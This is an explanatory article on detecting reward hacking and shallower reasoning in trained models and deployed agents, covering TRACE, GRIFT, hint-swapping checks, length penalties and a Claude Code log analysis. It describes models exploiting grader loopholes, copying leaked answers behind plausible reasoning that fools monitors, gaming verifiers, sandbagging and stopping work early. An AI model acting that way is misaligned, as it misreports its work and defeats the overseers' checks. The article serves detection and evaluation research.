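Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average difference in log-probability between two distributions. The other measure is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

$$\tfrac12\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{P(a)}-\sqrt{Q(a)}\Big)^2$$

The detector then takes either the mean of the distances over a run or their range, the difference between the largest and the smallest.

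The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task and flaw | Policies (bad ones) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, scope | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
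| Merging, concept | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, concept | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector did little better than guessing on at least one task, and none was best on every task. In the COVID task, the range worked much better than the mean, possibly because the bad policies differed from the trusted one on only a few important days. But someone monitoring a new task wouldn't know in advance which detector to use.

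These figures are also imprecise. The first task has seven bad policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs to rank, so 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 correctly. One more mistake would have lowered the figure to 76.2%. One author labelled the policies and left out the ambiguous ones, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

A more basic problem is that distance measures how much a policy has changed but not whether the change is good. Suppose the trusted policy brakes half the time in some situation. A policy that brakes 90% of the time and one that brakes 10% of the time both have a Hellinger distance of 0.11 from it, though one may be safer and the other may crash. The detector will also flag a much better policy. Nor can it separate a flawed reward from a failure to learn, because both move a policy away from the trusted one. An alarm is a reason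 to score the policy's behaviour directly, but it isn't enough to reject the policy.

### Adding a direction to the distance

Small differences in action can have large consequences. In Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked much like the reference policy but led to blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action.

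They also define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A usable proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. They call the proxy hackable if this happens with an optimal policy for it. The definition therefore uses the same comparison that Jueng made on the grid.

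Their main result combines the distance with the gain in proxy reward, and so gives some information about direction. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Let $g$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward and $G$ its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

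where $\chi^2$ measures how far the occupancy has moved. It grows quickly when the new policy often visits situations that the reference policy rarely did.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If the new policy spends 10% of its time in situations where the reference policy spent 1%, $\chi^2$ is 0.8 and the true reward must have risen by at least 0.67 standard deviations. If the reference policy spent 0.1% of its time there, $\chi^2$ is 9.8 and the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

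To use the bound, we have to estimate the correlation, which requires true scores for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. People can often provide these. But the bound isn't useful for a policy that does something the reference policy never did, which may be the kind of change that matters most.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. In the insulin task, where scores are negative and closer to zero is better, the reference policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. Penalising differences in action gave −73,400 at best, no improvement on the reference policy. Penalising differences in occupancy gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward itself. Both penalised results use the penalty weights that worked best on the true reward, and a team without access to that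 reward couldn't have chosen the weights so well.

A more recent approach is to look for signs of hacking inside the model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses small classifiers to score a language model's activations token by token, and reports that the signal often appears before the hack is visible in the final output. These classifiers detect a particular kind of bad behaviour, so they avoid the main weakness of a distance measure, which is that it responds to any change. But the experiments cover only one reward-hacking benchmark and a few model families, and the signal's pattern over time differed between models. For models that reason in text, another possible sign of hacking is that the model could already give its answer early in its reasoning.

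## Judging a policy that reasons less

A model that answers early may be hacking, but it may also have mastered the task and no longer need to work through every step. It may have memorised the answer, or it may have stopped checking its work, which saves tokens on most problems but causes mistakes on some. You can't tell which has happened from the length of the reasoning, partly because a model that copies an answer from its prompt can still write a page of plausible working first.

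### Measuring effort by cutting the reasoning short

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE. The test assumes that models exploit a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem, so a model that cheats should be able to earn the reward after only a small part of its reasoning.

The tester takes a finished response and cuts its chain of thought at several points, for example after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text. At each cut, the tester ends the reasoning and makes the model answer immediately. In mathematics, the researchers sample five answers at each cut and average their proxy reward. Plotting these averages against the share of the reasoning kept gives a curve, and the TRACE score is the area under it. With four equally spaced cuts and average rewards $r_1$ to $r_4$, one way to compute the area is

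$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{r_1}{2} + r_2 + r_3 + \frac{r_4}{2}\right)$$

A response that earns the full reward at every cut scores 1. Here are three invented responses:

| Response | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, hard problem | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Copies a leaked answer | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Honest, easy problem | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |

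With a suspicion threshold of 0.45, the test would correctly clear the first response and flag the second, but it would also wrongly flag the third.

The curve uses the proxy reward rather than correctness because a loophole may reward wrong answers. In one experiment, the checker accepted any negative number, and some models learned to reason normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Their reasoning looked fine, but when the researchers cut it short, the models gave negative answers even at the earliest cutoffs.

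### How well TRACE detects cheating

Wang, Joshi and colleagues inserted loopholes into mathematics and programming tasks, then trained some models with the loopholes and others without. In mathematics, they either put the correct answer at the start of the question, disguised as a problem number, or made the checker accept negative numbers. In programming, they either included a solution in the prompt, with an instruction not to use it, or made the checker accept any program that contained the word "else".

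TRACE achieved higher F1 scores than a monitor, a larger language model that reads the reasoning and judges whether it is genuine. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6. The monitor scored less than 0.1 there because the model had written convincing explanations for solutions it had copied.

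In the mathematics runs, reasoning length and distance from the starting model changed in similar ways during training for the honest model and the cheating one, so neither measure separated them. Distance responds to any change in the model, which is also its weakness in Pan and colleagues' trusted-policy detectors.

The F1 score near 1.0 is less impressive if almost every response is a hack, because a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95 when hacks make up 90% of responses. Detecting hacks while they are still spreading is a harder and more useful test.

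Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran that test on similar tasks in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. In the early steps of mathematics training, TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53 and the monitor's was at most 0.43. In programming, TRACE again scored about 0.6. The researchers were promoting a rival method, but one of them had also worked on TRACE.

The paper's method, GRIFT, computes how the model's parameters would need to change to make a given piece of reasoning more likely. It sorts responses into two groups by the direction of that change, and a judge reads 16 examples from each to decide which group is cheating. GRIFT scored about 0.8 in programming and worked from the earliest checkpoints in mathematics, although it got worse once more than 90% of responses were hacks.

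Their experiments also show how much damage a loophole can do. A model trained on clean mathematics problems solved 48.4% of the test problems. The same model trained with leaked answers scored 67.9% when the answers were in the prompt, but it genuinely solved only 5.7%.

A monitor that reads the reasoning can still catch some exploits. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with an expression such as 3 × 3 + 3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these hints, and the monitor could catch them because they had to write out the calculation. TRACE is more useful for loopholes that models can exploit without writing out any steps.

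(Another tool with the same name is unrelated. The TRACE in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) is a collection of 517 examples for testing detectors.)

### When an honest model answers early

TRACE's threshold is the model's average score before reinforcement learning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues argue that this represents normal effort on the easiest problems, so a model that later needs a smaller share of its reasoning on harder problems is probably cheating. But those harder problems may also be easy for a model that has improved a lot.

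Their experiments are somewhat reassuring, because honest training left the TRACE score flat under their main algorithm, RLOO, and lowered it under GRPO. However, in the later study, a model of the same size trained on clean problems from the same dataset still failed more than half of the test problems. These runs are therefore weak evidence about a model that has mastered its task.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that models often settled on an answer early even without a loophole to exploit. They tested two large reasoning models on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When forced to answer near the start of their reasoning, the models were already fairly accurate on MMLU-Redux but near chance on GPQA-Diamond, where their accuracy improved as the reasoning went on. Larger models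 in the DeepSeek-R1 family also settled on their answers earlier, as one would expect if they knew more.

Even on hard questions, a model often keeps writing after it has reached its final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on its harder benchmarks, 32–67% of the reasoning tokens came after the answer last changed.

TRACE measures a share of the reasoning, not an amount, so its score depends on how long a model continues after finding the answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer after 200 tokens in each case. It scores about 0.5 if it stops at 400 tokens, 0.75 if it continues to 800 with needless checking, and 0.2 if it learns to stop at 250. Overthinking can therefore push an honest model over the threshold for flagging cheating, and training a cheating model to be brief could bring it back under.

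Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the problem with overthinking. They suggest measuring how much the score rises on clean questions and adjusting the threshold to match, but they did not test this. The adjustment will miss the effect of mastery unless the clean questions include some that the trained model finds easy.

The threshold can also be too high if the starting model already exploits some hints, because this raises its average score and makes later cheating stand out less. Multiple-choice questions are a different problem because a model can guess the answer without using its reasoning. The researchers also expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach models to hide their cheating until the end of the reasoning, though they haven't tried it.

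TRACE can't score a response that contains no reasoning. In the programming task with the flawed checker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to skip reasoning entirely, and the researchers left it out of the comparison. A team that uses TRACE should count such responses separately, because dropping them would remove the most extreme cases from the average.

### Changing the hint or closing the loophole

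A high TRACE score is a reason to test for a loophole directly. When a prompt contains a hint, the tester can replace it with a wrong one and see whether the model follows it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues used this check to decide which responses counted as hacks in the first place. They call it stricter than just removing the hint, and the table shows why:

| What the model does | Correct hint | No hint | Wrong hint |
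|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem and ignores the hint | Right | Right | Right |
| Could solve the problem but copies the hint | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Cannot solve the problem and copies the hint | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Removing the hint shows whether the model can do the task without it, and changing the hint shows whether the model was using it. It makes sense to run both tests, because the second model in the table needs only a prompt without the hint, while the third has yet to learn the task.

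When the checker is flawed, the tester can rescore the same response with a corrected version. A response that passes only the flawed checker has exploited the flaw.

Running each version of a problem several times separates copying from bad luck, which a single attempt can't do. Suppose a model ignores hints and solves a problem 70% of the time. If it gets the problem right with the correct hint, it still has a 30% chance of failing with the wrong one, and the test would then mislabel it as cheating.

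*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks in which a model must work out a general rule from examples. Suppose the task is to explain why some trains go east, and the model lists the eastbound trains by name. A checker that tests only whether the output sorts the trains correctly will accept the list. If the tester renames all the trains consistently, a real rule still works but the list fails. The study found such shortcuts in models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5, but not in the models trained without it, such as GPT-4.5. Including the renaming test in training eliminated the shortcuts.

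The shortcuts became more common as models used more computation to answer. This counts against TRACE's assumption that cheating takes less effort, and means that long reasoning is not evidence of honesty.

All these checks require the tester to suspect a particular loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues tried to find unknown loopholes by sorting responses into two groups by TRACE score and asking a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the disguised problem numbers. But they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

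### Checking for memorised answers

A model that has memorised a benchmark may pass every loophole test, since the checker works and the prompt contains no hint. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests for this by giving the model only part of a problem, such as the first 60%. If the model completes the missing text word for word, or answers correctly without it, it has probably seen the problem before.

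This test can be wrong in both directions, as *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) discusses. If only a few words are missing, a model may guess them from the context. Later training can also hide memorisation. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tried ten detection methods on models deliberately fine-tuned on benchmark problems. The evidence was detectable at first, but further GRPO training on clean problems could conceal it. A clean result on the final checkpoint is therefore weak evidence, and using new problems or changing the numbers in old ones is safer.

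Together, these tests can separate the four explanations for an early answer:

| Explanation | Close the loophole or change the hint | Change the numbers in the problem | Compare with the reference policy on new, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered the task | Still right | Still right | As good or better |
| Memorised the answer | Still right | Often wrong | No better, despite a higher benchmark score |
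| Found a loophole | Often wrong | Still rewarded while the loophole is open | No better once the loophole is closed |
| Stopped checking | Little change | Little change | Worse, with more careless errors |

More than one explanation can apply to the same model.

### Where shorter reasoning saves tokens without losing accuracy

Developers often shorten a model's reasoning on purpose, either by training it to be brief or without training, as with the lowered effort setting in Claude Code. An average score is a poor way to judge the result, because the reasoning may get shorter mostly on easy problems while performance drops mostly on hard ones.

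*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a good reason to expect this split. When researchers put errors into models' reasoning, the models mostly still reached the right answer on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they followed the altered reasoning even when it was wrong. The effect depended on how hard the task was for that particular model.

*DyCon* (2026) compares a model's accuracy when it reasons in full with its accuracy when prompted to skip most of the reasoning. Skipping reduced accuracy on hard competition problems but had much less effect on the school-level GSM8K. The model had no chance to adapt, so this shows the effect of cutting reasoning abruptly, whereas training can teach a model which parts to leave out.

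Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to give shorter answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made its answers much longer. Their method, GFPO, samples 16 or 24 answers to each problem and trains the model on only the shortest few. An adaptive version keeps more answers on harder problems, which puts less pressure on the model to be brief there.

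"Sample More to Think Less", the paper that introduced GFPO, divides the AIME 2025 problems into four groups by how often the starting model failed them. On the easiest group, every version solved 98–99%. On the hardest, most versions of GFPO did slightly worse than ordinary training, but the adaptive version solved 27.0%, compared with 26.6% for ordinary training. It also removed 60% of the extra length that ordinary training added on those problems.

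The researchers report no statistically significant loss of accuracy on any benchmark. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, seven or eight in each difficulty group, so a modest loss would be hard to detect. All nine versions of GFPO scored 1.6 to 3.9 percentage points lower than ordinary training on AIME 2025, but higher on Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems.

On AIME 2025, the adaptive version used about 2,000 fewer tokens per problem and solved 1.6 percentage points fewer problems. If the difference in accuracy is real, it saved about 125,000 tokens for each additional problem it failed to solve. Whether that is harmful depends on what the policy is for. It could be a good trade for a homework helper but a bad one for a system that looks for proofs.

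### The problems a model can sometimes solve

In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question from several small models and grouped the questions by how often the model was right. The length of the reasoning made little difference on questions that the model got right more than 75% or less than 25% of the time, so the hardest questions are not always the ones at risk when a policy reasons less. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest when the reasoning was about as long as that of a typical correct answer, and it fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

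This fits with the losses on competition problems. A model has more accuracy to lose on problems it solves half the time than on problems it almost never solves. "Hard" should therefore mean hard for the reference policy, and the problems to watch are those it solves some of the time.

The link between length and accuracy alone doesn't prove that changing the length changes the accuracy, since a model may write more because it has already gone wrong. So the researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a simple penalty on length. Its reasoning became shorter at every level of difficulty. Accuracy fell slightly on the easiest questions, hardly changed on the hardest, and improved on many that the model had originally solved 25–50% of the time.

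The paper's own method, CARE, decides separately for each question whether to penalise or reward length. It samples 16 answers, then penalises length if the shorter half are more often correct and rewards it if the longer half are. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 11,078 |
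| Ordinary GRPO | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| DAST, which sets length targets by difficulty | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Part of the gain over the untrained model may come from the test's limit of 16,384 tokens. On AIME 2025, the untrained model's answers averaged nearly 13,000 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit. The comparison with ordinary GRPO is fairer, and CARE still did better while using 11% fewer tokens.

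Less re-checking can also be harmless. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 attempts at AIME 2024 problems by a small model. Among attempts of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and more self-contradiction. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), training removed many unnecessary checks while keeping the original accuracy at every difficulty level of the MATH-500 benchmark. In one example, the original model checked its answer seven more times after finding it, while one trained version checked three times and another not at all.

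Those trained models still wrote more on harder problems, which is a healthy pattern. A model that writes less on harder problems deserves a closer look. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted the tokens that leading models used in failed attempts at very difficult mathematics. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on the easiest level and 73,900 on the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 31,300 to 19,900. According to the study, the simplest explanation is that the models gave up on each approach sooner. That may be sensible if they had no chance of succeeding, so a tester should check whether a longer attempt ever works.

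### When the pressure to be brief is too strong

A badly designed length penalty can make a model much less accurate. In one experiment in *ExpThink* (2026), a correct answer that was too long received zero reward, the same as a wrong one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to write very short answers that were mostly wrong. Its accuracy fell to 7.9% on AIME 2024 and 43.6% on MATH-500, far below where it had started.

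Such a penalty can also stop a model from learning to solve hard problems. *DLER* (2025) describes training that cut off every answer at 4,000 tokens. Hard problems needed longer answers, so all 16 attempts at one often earned zero reward and gave the model nothing to learn from. Training then concentrated on short, easy problems, and the model settled at about 2,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed helped the model use more of the available length.

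Another solution is to delay the length penalty until the model solves a problem reliably. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) does this, and penalises an answer only if it is longer than the model's own correct solutions suggest it needs to be. This shortened reasoning by 20–40% with similar or better accuracy.

A penalty that works at first can fail later. When He, Zhou and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with the simple length penalty, its reasoning first became shorter with no loss of accuracy. Then it grew longer again, mostly because wrong answers were getting longer. The researchers suspect that the model was losing its ability to finish a valid solution. On a plot of average length, the return to the original length could look like a recovery. Plotting correct and incorrect answers separately shows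 the problem.

### Losses outside mathematics

Accuracy on mathematics can also stay high while other behaviour gets worse. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after various methods of shortening their reasoning. After training with L1, a method that teaches a model to keep to a length budget, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 58.8% of harmful requests, down from 68.8%, and completed more harmful tasks when acting as an agent. But it did better on a multilingual knowledge test and was slightly better at recognising questions it couldn't answer from the text provided.

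The damage depended on the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 hardly changed the response to harmful requests, but the model recognised only 34.6% of unanswerable questions, down from 51.0%. Prompting alone can also do damage. Adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's instructions lowered its rate of safe responses from 68.8% to 63.0%.

A version of DPO designed to preserve safety shortened reasoning by 19.3% with smaller losses. On one model, it raised the rate of safe responses from 71.5% to 82.2%. Shorter reasoning therefore doesn't have to make a model less safe, but a team that shortens it should test refusals and unanswerable questions as well as accuracy.

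## Monitoring a deployed agent for shallower work

An agent can also start working less thoroughly after its release, without further training. A deployed agent is a model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and settings and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. Changing the harness can therefore narrow the agent's policy, as training can.

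This happened in early 2026 to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In early March, users began to complain that it had become careless. One of them published a detailed analysis of saved logs, and Anthropic later traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The user's analysis and Anthropic's explanation are less consistent than they first appear.

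### What the logs recorded

benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published figures from 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1. A tool call is one action, such as opening a file or running a test.

| Measure | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
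| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

In the first period, the agent usually read the file it was about to change, looked at related files and searched for other uses of the same code. By March, it often made the edit without taking these steps first. The damage was sometimes visible in the code, such as when the agent inserted new lines between a comment and the function it described.

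These measures don't require an answer key or access to the model's reasoning, which mattered here because the saved logs stopped including the reasoning text in mid-March. benvanik estimated the reasoning's length from a signature stored with each block, which had a correlation of 0.97 with the length in 7,146 blocks where both were available. The estimated median fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and was about 600 after March 12.

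According to the analysis, the cause was the hiding of the model's reasoning, which spread to all sessions in the same week as the complaints. bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News that this change affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. The estimates are consistent with that, since most of the estimated fall came before the hiding began.

### How far to trust the figures

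If the baseline's 72 edits to unread files are 6.2% of its total, it contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the last period. Chance is still a poor explanation for the rise to 24.2%. If every edit were independent, the margin of error on the 6.2% would be about 1.4 percentage points. Edits within a session tend to resemble each other, which could easily double the margin, but the upper end would then be only about 9%, still well below 24.2%.

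A bigger problem is that the agent may not have been doing the same kind of work throughout. It read 21.8 files per edit in the first week, then 6.3 and 5.2 in the next two. The first week probably involved a lot of exploring and little editing, so it makes a poor baseline. Measured from either of the next two weeks, the fall to 2.0 is still more than 60%.

Benvanik also used the agent differently, going from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects in early March. A different mix of tasks can change the number of files read per edit even if the agent works the same way on each kind of task. For example, if an agent reads eight files per edit on hard tasks and two on easy ones, its overall ratio is 6.8 when hard tasks account for 80% of its edits and 2.6 when they account for 10%. About a quarter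 of March's requests to the model also came from subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts. If a subagent reads a file and reports back, the main agent's next edit can look like an edit to an unread file.

Claude wrote the analysis itself and ended it with a plea to have its ability to think restored. The analysis wasn't checked carefully enough. It reports that the agent tried to stop work too early 173 times, but its breakdown by category adds up to 149 and its breakdown by date to 176. It also counts 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, which is impossible if every prompt leads to at least one request. The February request log must be incomplete, so the reported eightyfold rise in requests in March is unreliable.

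The count of early stops also can't be compared with February, because the script that produces it did not exist then. The script searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes the agent continue if it finds one. According to the analysis, it caught 173 cases in 17 days after March 8 and none before. But benvanik wrote the script in response to early stopping and added each phrase after a particular incident.

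The fair comparison is to search the February logs for the same phrases. At March's rate, those logs should contain roughly 25 matches, so finding none would be real evidence of a change. The test would still be somewhat biased towards finding a change, because the phrases came from March and the search would miss any different wording the agent used when it stopped early in February.

### Three changes meant to save time or tokens

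Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which dates from April 23, describes what the company found.

| Change | In force | Intended benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Shorter waits, fewer tokens | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user resumed a session after an hour | March 26 – April 10 | Faster resumption | A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn |
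| Limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers | April 16 – 20 | Less wordy output | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

None of these changes affected the model's weights, and people who used the same models through Anthropic's API, without the Claude Code harness, were unaffected. Retraining would therefore have been the wrong remedy. Anthropic fixed all three problems by reverting changes to the harness or repairing it.

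The company deliberately made medium effort the default. In internal tests, it was slightly less intelligent than high effort but much faster on most tasks. By the standard of harm, that trade could have been good for simple jobs, but users told the company they would rather have high effort by default and lower it themselves. Most people never changed the default, so they got the same trade on easy and hard work.

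The second change deleted the agent's reasoning on every turn, which removed its record of why it had made earlier edits. It also didn't save resources, because the system could no longer reuse stored work from the previous request. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the company's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Weeks of testing had shown no loss from the word limits. Engineers found the 3% drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line.

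### The decline that started too early

These changes came too late to explain the start of the logged decline. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first change. The second change came six days before the logs end, and the third came after them. The growth in use, which benvanik dates to early March, also came too late.

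The timing of the fall better fits a different event, on February 9. According to bcherny, Opus 4.6 launched that day and Claude Code began, by default, to let the model decide how long to reason. That date is within the baseline period, so the earliest sessions presumably used an older model. New weights, the new way of reasoning or a change in the work could each have contributed to the fall.

In the same discussion, the logs' author told bcherny that the shallow reasoning persisted with effort set to maximum and the new default switched off. If those settings applied throughout, neither change of default explains these logs. But the author didn't say when the settings took effect. Rerunning the February tasks with each model and setting would distinguish between these explanations, which the logs alone can't do.

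The case is therefore good evidence that small efficiency changes can make an agent worse without internal tests showing it, but weaker evidence about why this agent stopped reading files.

### Choosing what to track

Files read per edit is a useful ratio, but it varies a lot when there are few edits, as in the week it reached 21.8. The share of edits made to unread files is steadier because it can't exceed 100%. Other useful measures for a coding agent are how often it runs the tests after a change and how often it rewrites a whole file instead of editing part of it. A research agent would need different measures, such as sources opened per claim.

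None of these ratios shows harm by itself, because an agent that already knows a codebase can safely read less of it. The ratios have to be read alongside an outcome, such as the share of changes that programmers later undo. User interruptions can partly substitute for that outcome, though a user who has lost trust in an agent may interrupt it sooner for the same behaviour. The ratios should also stay out of the agent's training reward, because an agent can raise them by opening files it doesn't need.

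Monitoring needs a baseline recorded before the agent's work becomes shallower. Claude Code deletes old logs by default, after 20 days according to the log author's exchange with bcherny, so most users had no earlier logs to compare with. benvanik lost the detailed logs for most of January, a month with more user prompts than either of the next two.

The baseline should also stay fixed, for the same reason as with policy entropy. Comparing each week with the one before would have given one clear warning in mid-February, then missed the drift from 2.8 to 1.6 over the next six weeks.

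The cleanest baseline is a fixed set of tasks that a team runs regularly on the exact version its users have. Keeping the tasks fixed prevents changes in the mix of work from affecting the comparison. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

### Splitting results by difficulty

Testing hard tasks separately also takes far fewer runs. Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks are hard, and its success rate on them falls from 60% to 40% while nothing else changes. Its overall success rate falls by one percentage point, say from 90% to 89%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, a team would need to test each version on nearly 15,000 random tasks. If it tested only hard tasks, it would need about 95 per version.

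As with reasoning length, "hard" should mean hard for the reference version. Otherwise, some tasks the new version has become worse at will move into the hard group and distort the comparison.

It also helps to test a change separately on the sessions it targets. The deletion bug affected only sessions that a user resumed after an hour. If such sessions are 5% of the total and their failure rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the overall rate rises by only half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

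### Testing whether behaviour has changed

A permutation test is a simple way to check whether a difference between the two periods could be due to chance. The analyst calculates the difference, shuffles the period labels among the sessions many times, and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large. All the edits in a session should keep the same label, because they aren't independent. Labels should be shuffled only among sessions from the same project and level of difficulty, so that a change in the mix of work doesn't look like a change in the agent.

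The weekly figures allow a rough version. The logs cover ten weeks, and the three highest ratios are in the first three. If nothing had changed and the weeks were interchangeable, the chance of that would be

$$1\Big/\binom{10}{3} = \frac{1}{120}$$

If ten weekly values are random, the chance that every value before a given date is higher than every value after it is below 1%, provided the analyst chose a date near the middle beforehand. If the analyst can pick any date after seeing the data, the chance that at least one date separates the values this way is about 22%. When an investigation starts with a complaint, the analyst has usually seen the data first, but can avoid this problem by choosing a date from one user's logs and testing it on another's.

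Repeated testing causes a similar problem. A team that checks five ratios every week at the 1% level should expect two or three false alarms a year by chance.

The test also doesn't show when the change began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an auditing agent dated the start of reward hacking in training runs. The agent first searched broadly across the run for a suspicious pattern, then found one checkpoint before the change and one after it, and narrowed the gap between them. Looking at only the first and last checkpoints could show that hacking had occurred, but not when it started. The successful cases mostly involved repeated words or templates, so the method may work less well for subtler changes.

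To apply this to a product, developers need to keep old versions that can still run. If they save a version each day, about six comparisons are enough to find the day of a lasting change within a two-month period. The Claude Code decline started in mid-February, so a change made on March 4 can't have started it. Comparing only January with late March could not have ruled out that change.

### Releasing and reverting changes one at a time

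Anthropic says its three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. It began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

A gradual release helps if the developer chooses at random which users get the new version first. Users with and without the new version then work in the same weeks on the same kinds of task, so a new model or a busy month affects both groups equally. For changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence, the company now plans gradual releases, a broader set of evaluations and a waiting period.

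Reverting one change at a time shows which of several changes caused the harm, as it did with the word limits, but it can fail when changes interact. Anthropic found that the word limits hurt coding in combination with other changes to the instructions. If two changes are harmful only together, reverting either one fixes the problem, so each looks like the sole cause. If either change alone is enough to cause the full harm, reverting only one improves nothing, so neither looks like a cause. Adding each change separately to the last good version distinguishes these cases.

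### Why most alarms can be false

Ratios describe an agent's work over many sessions. Many teams also want to find individual sessions in which the agent skipped work and reported success. Nobody can read all the logs, so these teams use another model to search them.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how reliably AI auditors catch misbehaviour in transcripts that human reviewers had labelled for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. With false alarms on 5% of the good transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure may not apply to real cases, because researchers had typically produced those examples by instructing a model to sabotage its task.

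Even a very good auditor produces mostly false alarms if bad sessions are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions are bad, and an auditor catches 98% of them but also flags 10% of the good ones. It correctly flags 196 of the 200 bad sessions and wrongly flags 980 of the 9,800 good ones. Only one alarm in six is real. In general, if $p$ is the share of bad sessions, $c$ the share of them that the auditor catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

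$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

It rises to 29% when $f$ is 5% and to 67% when $f$ is 1%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more here than catching the remaining four bad sessions.

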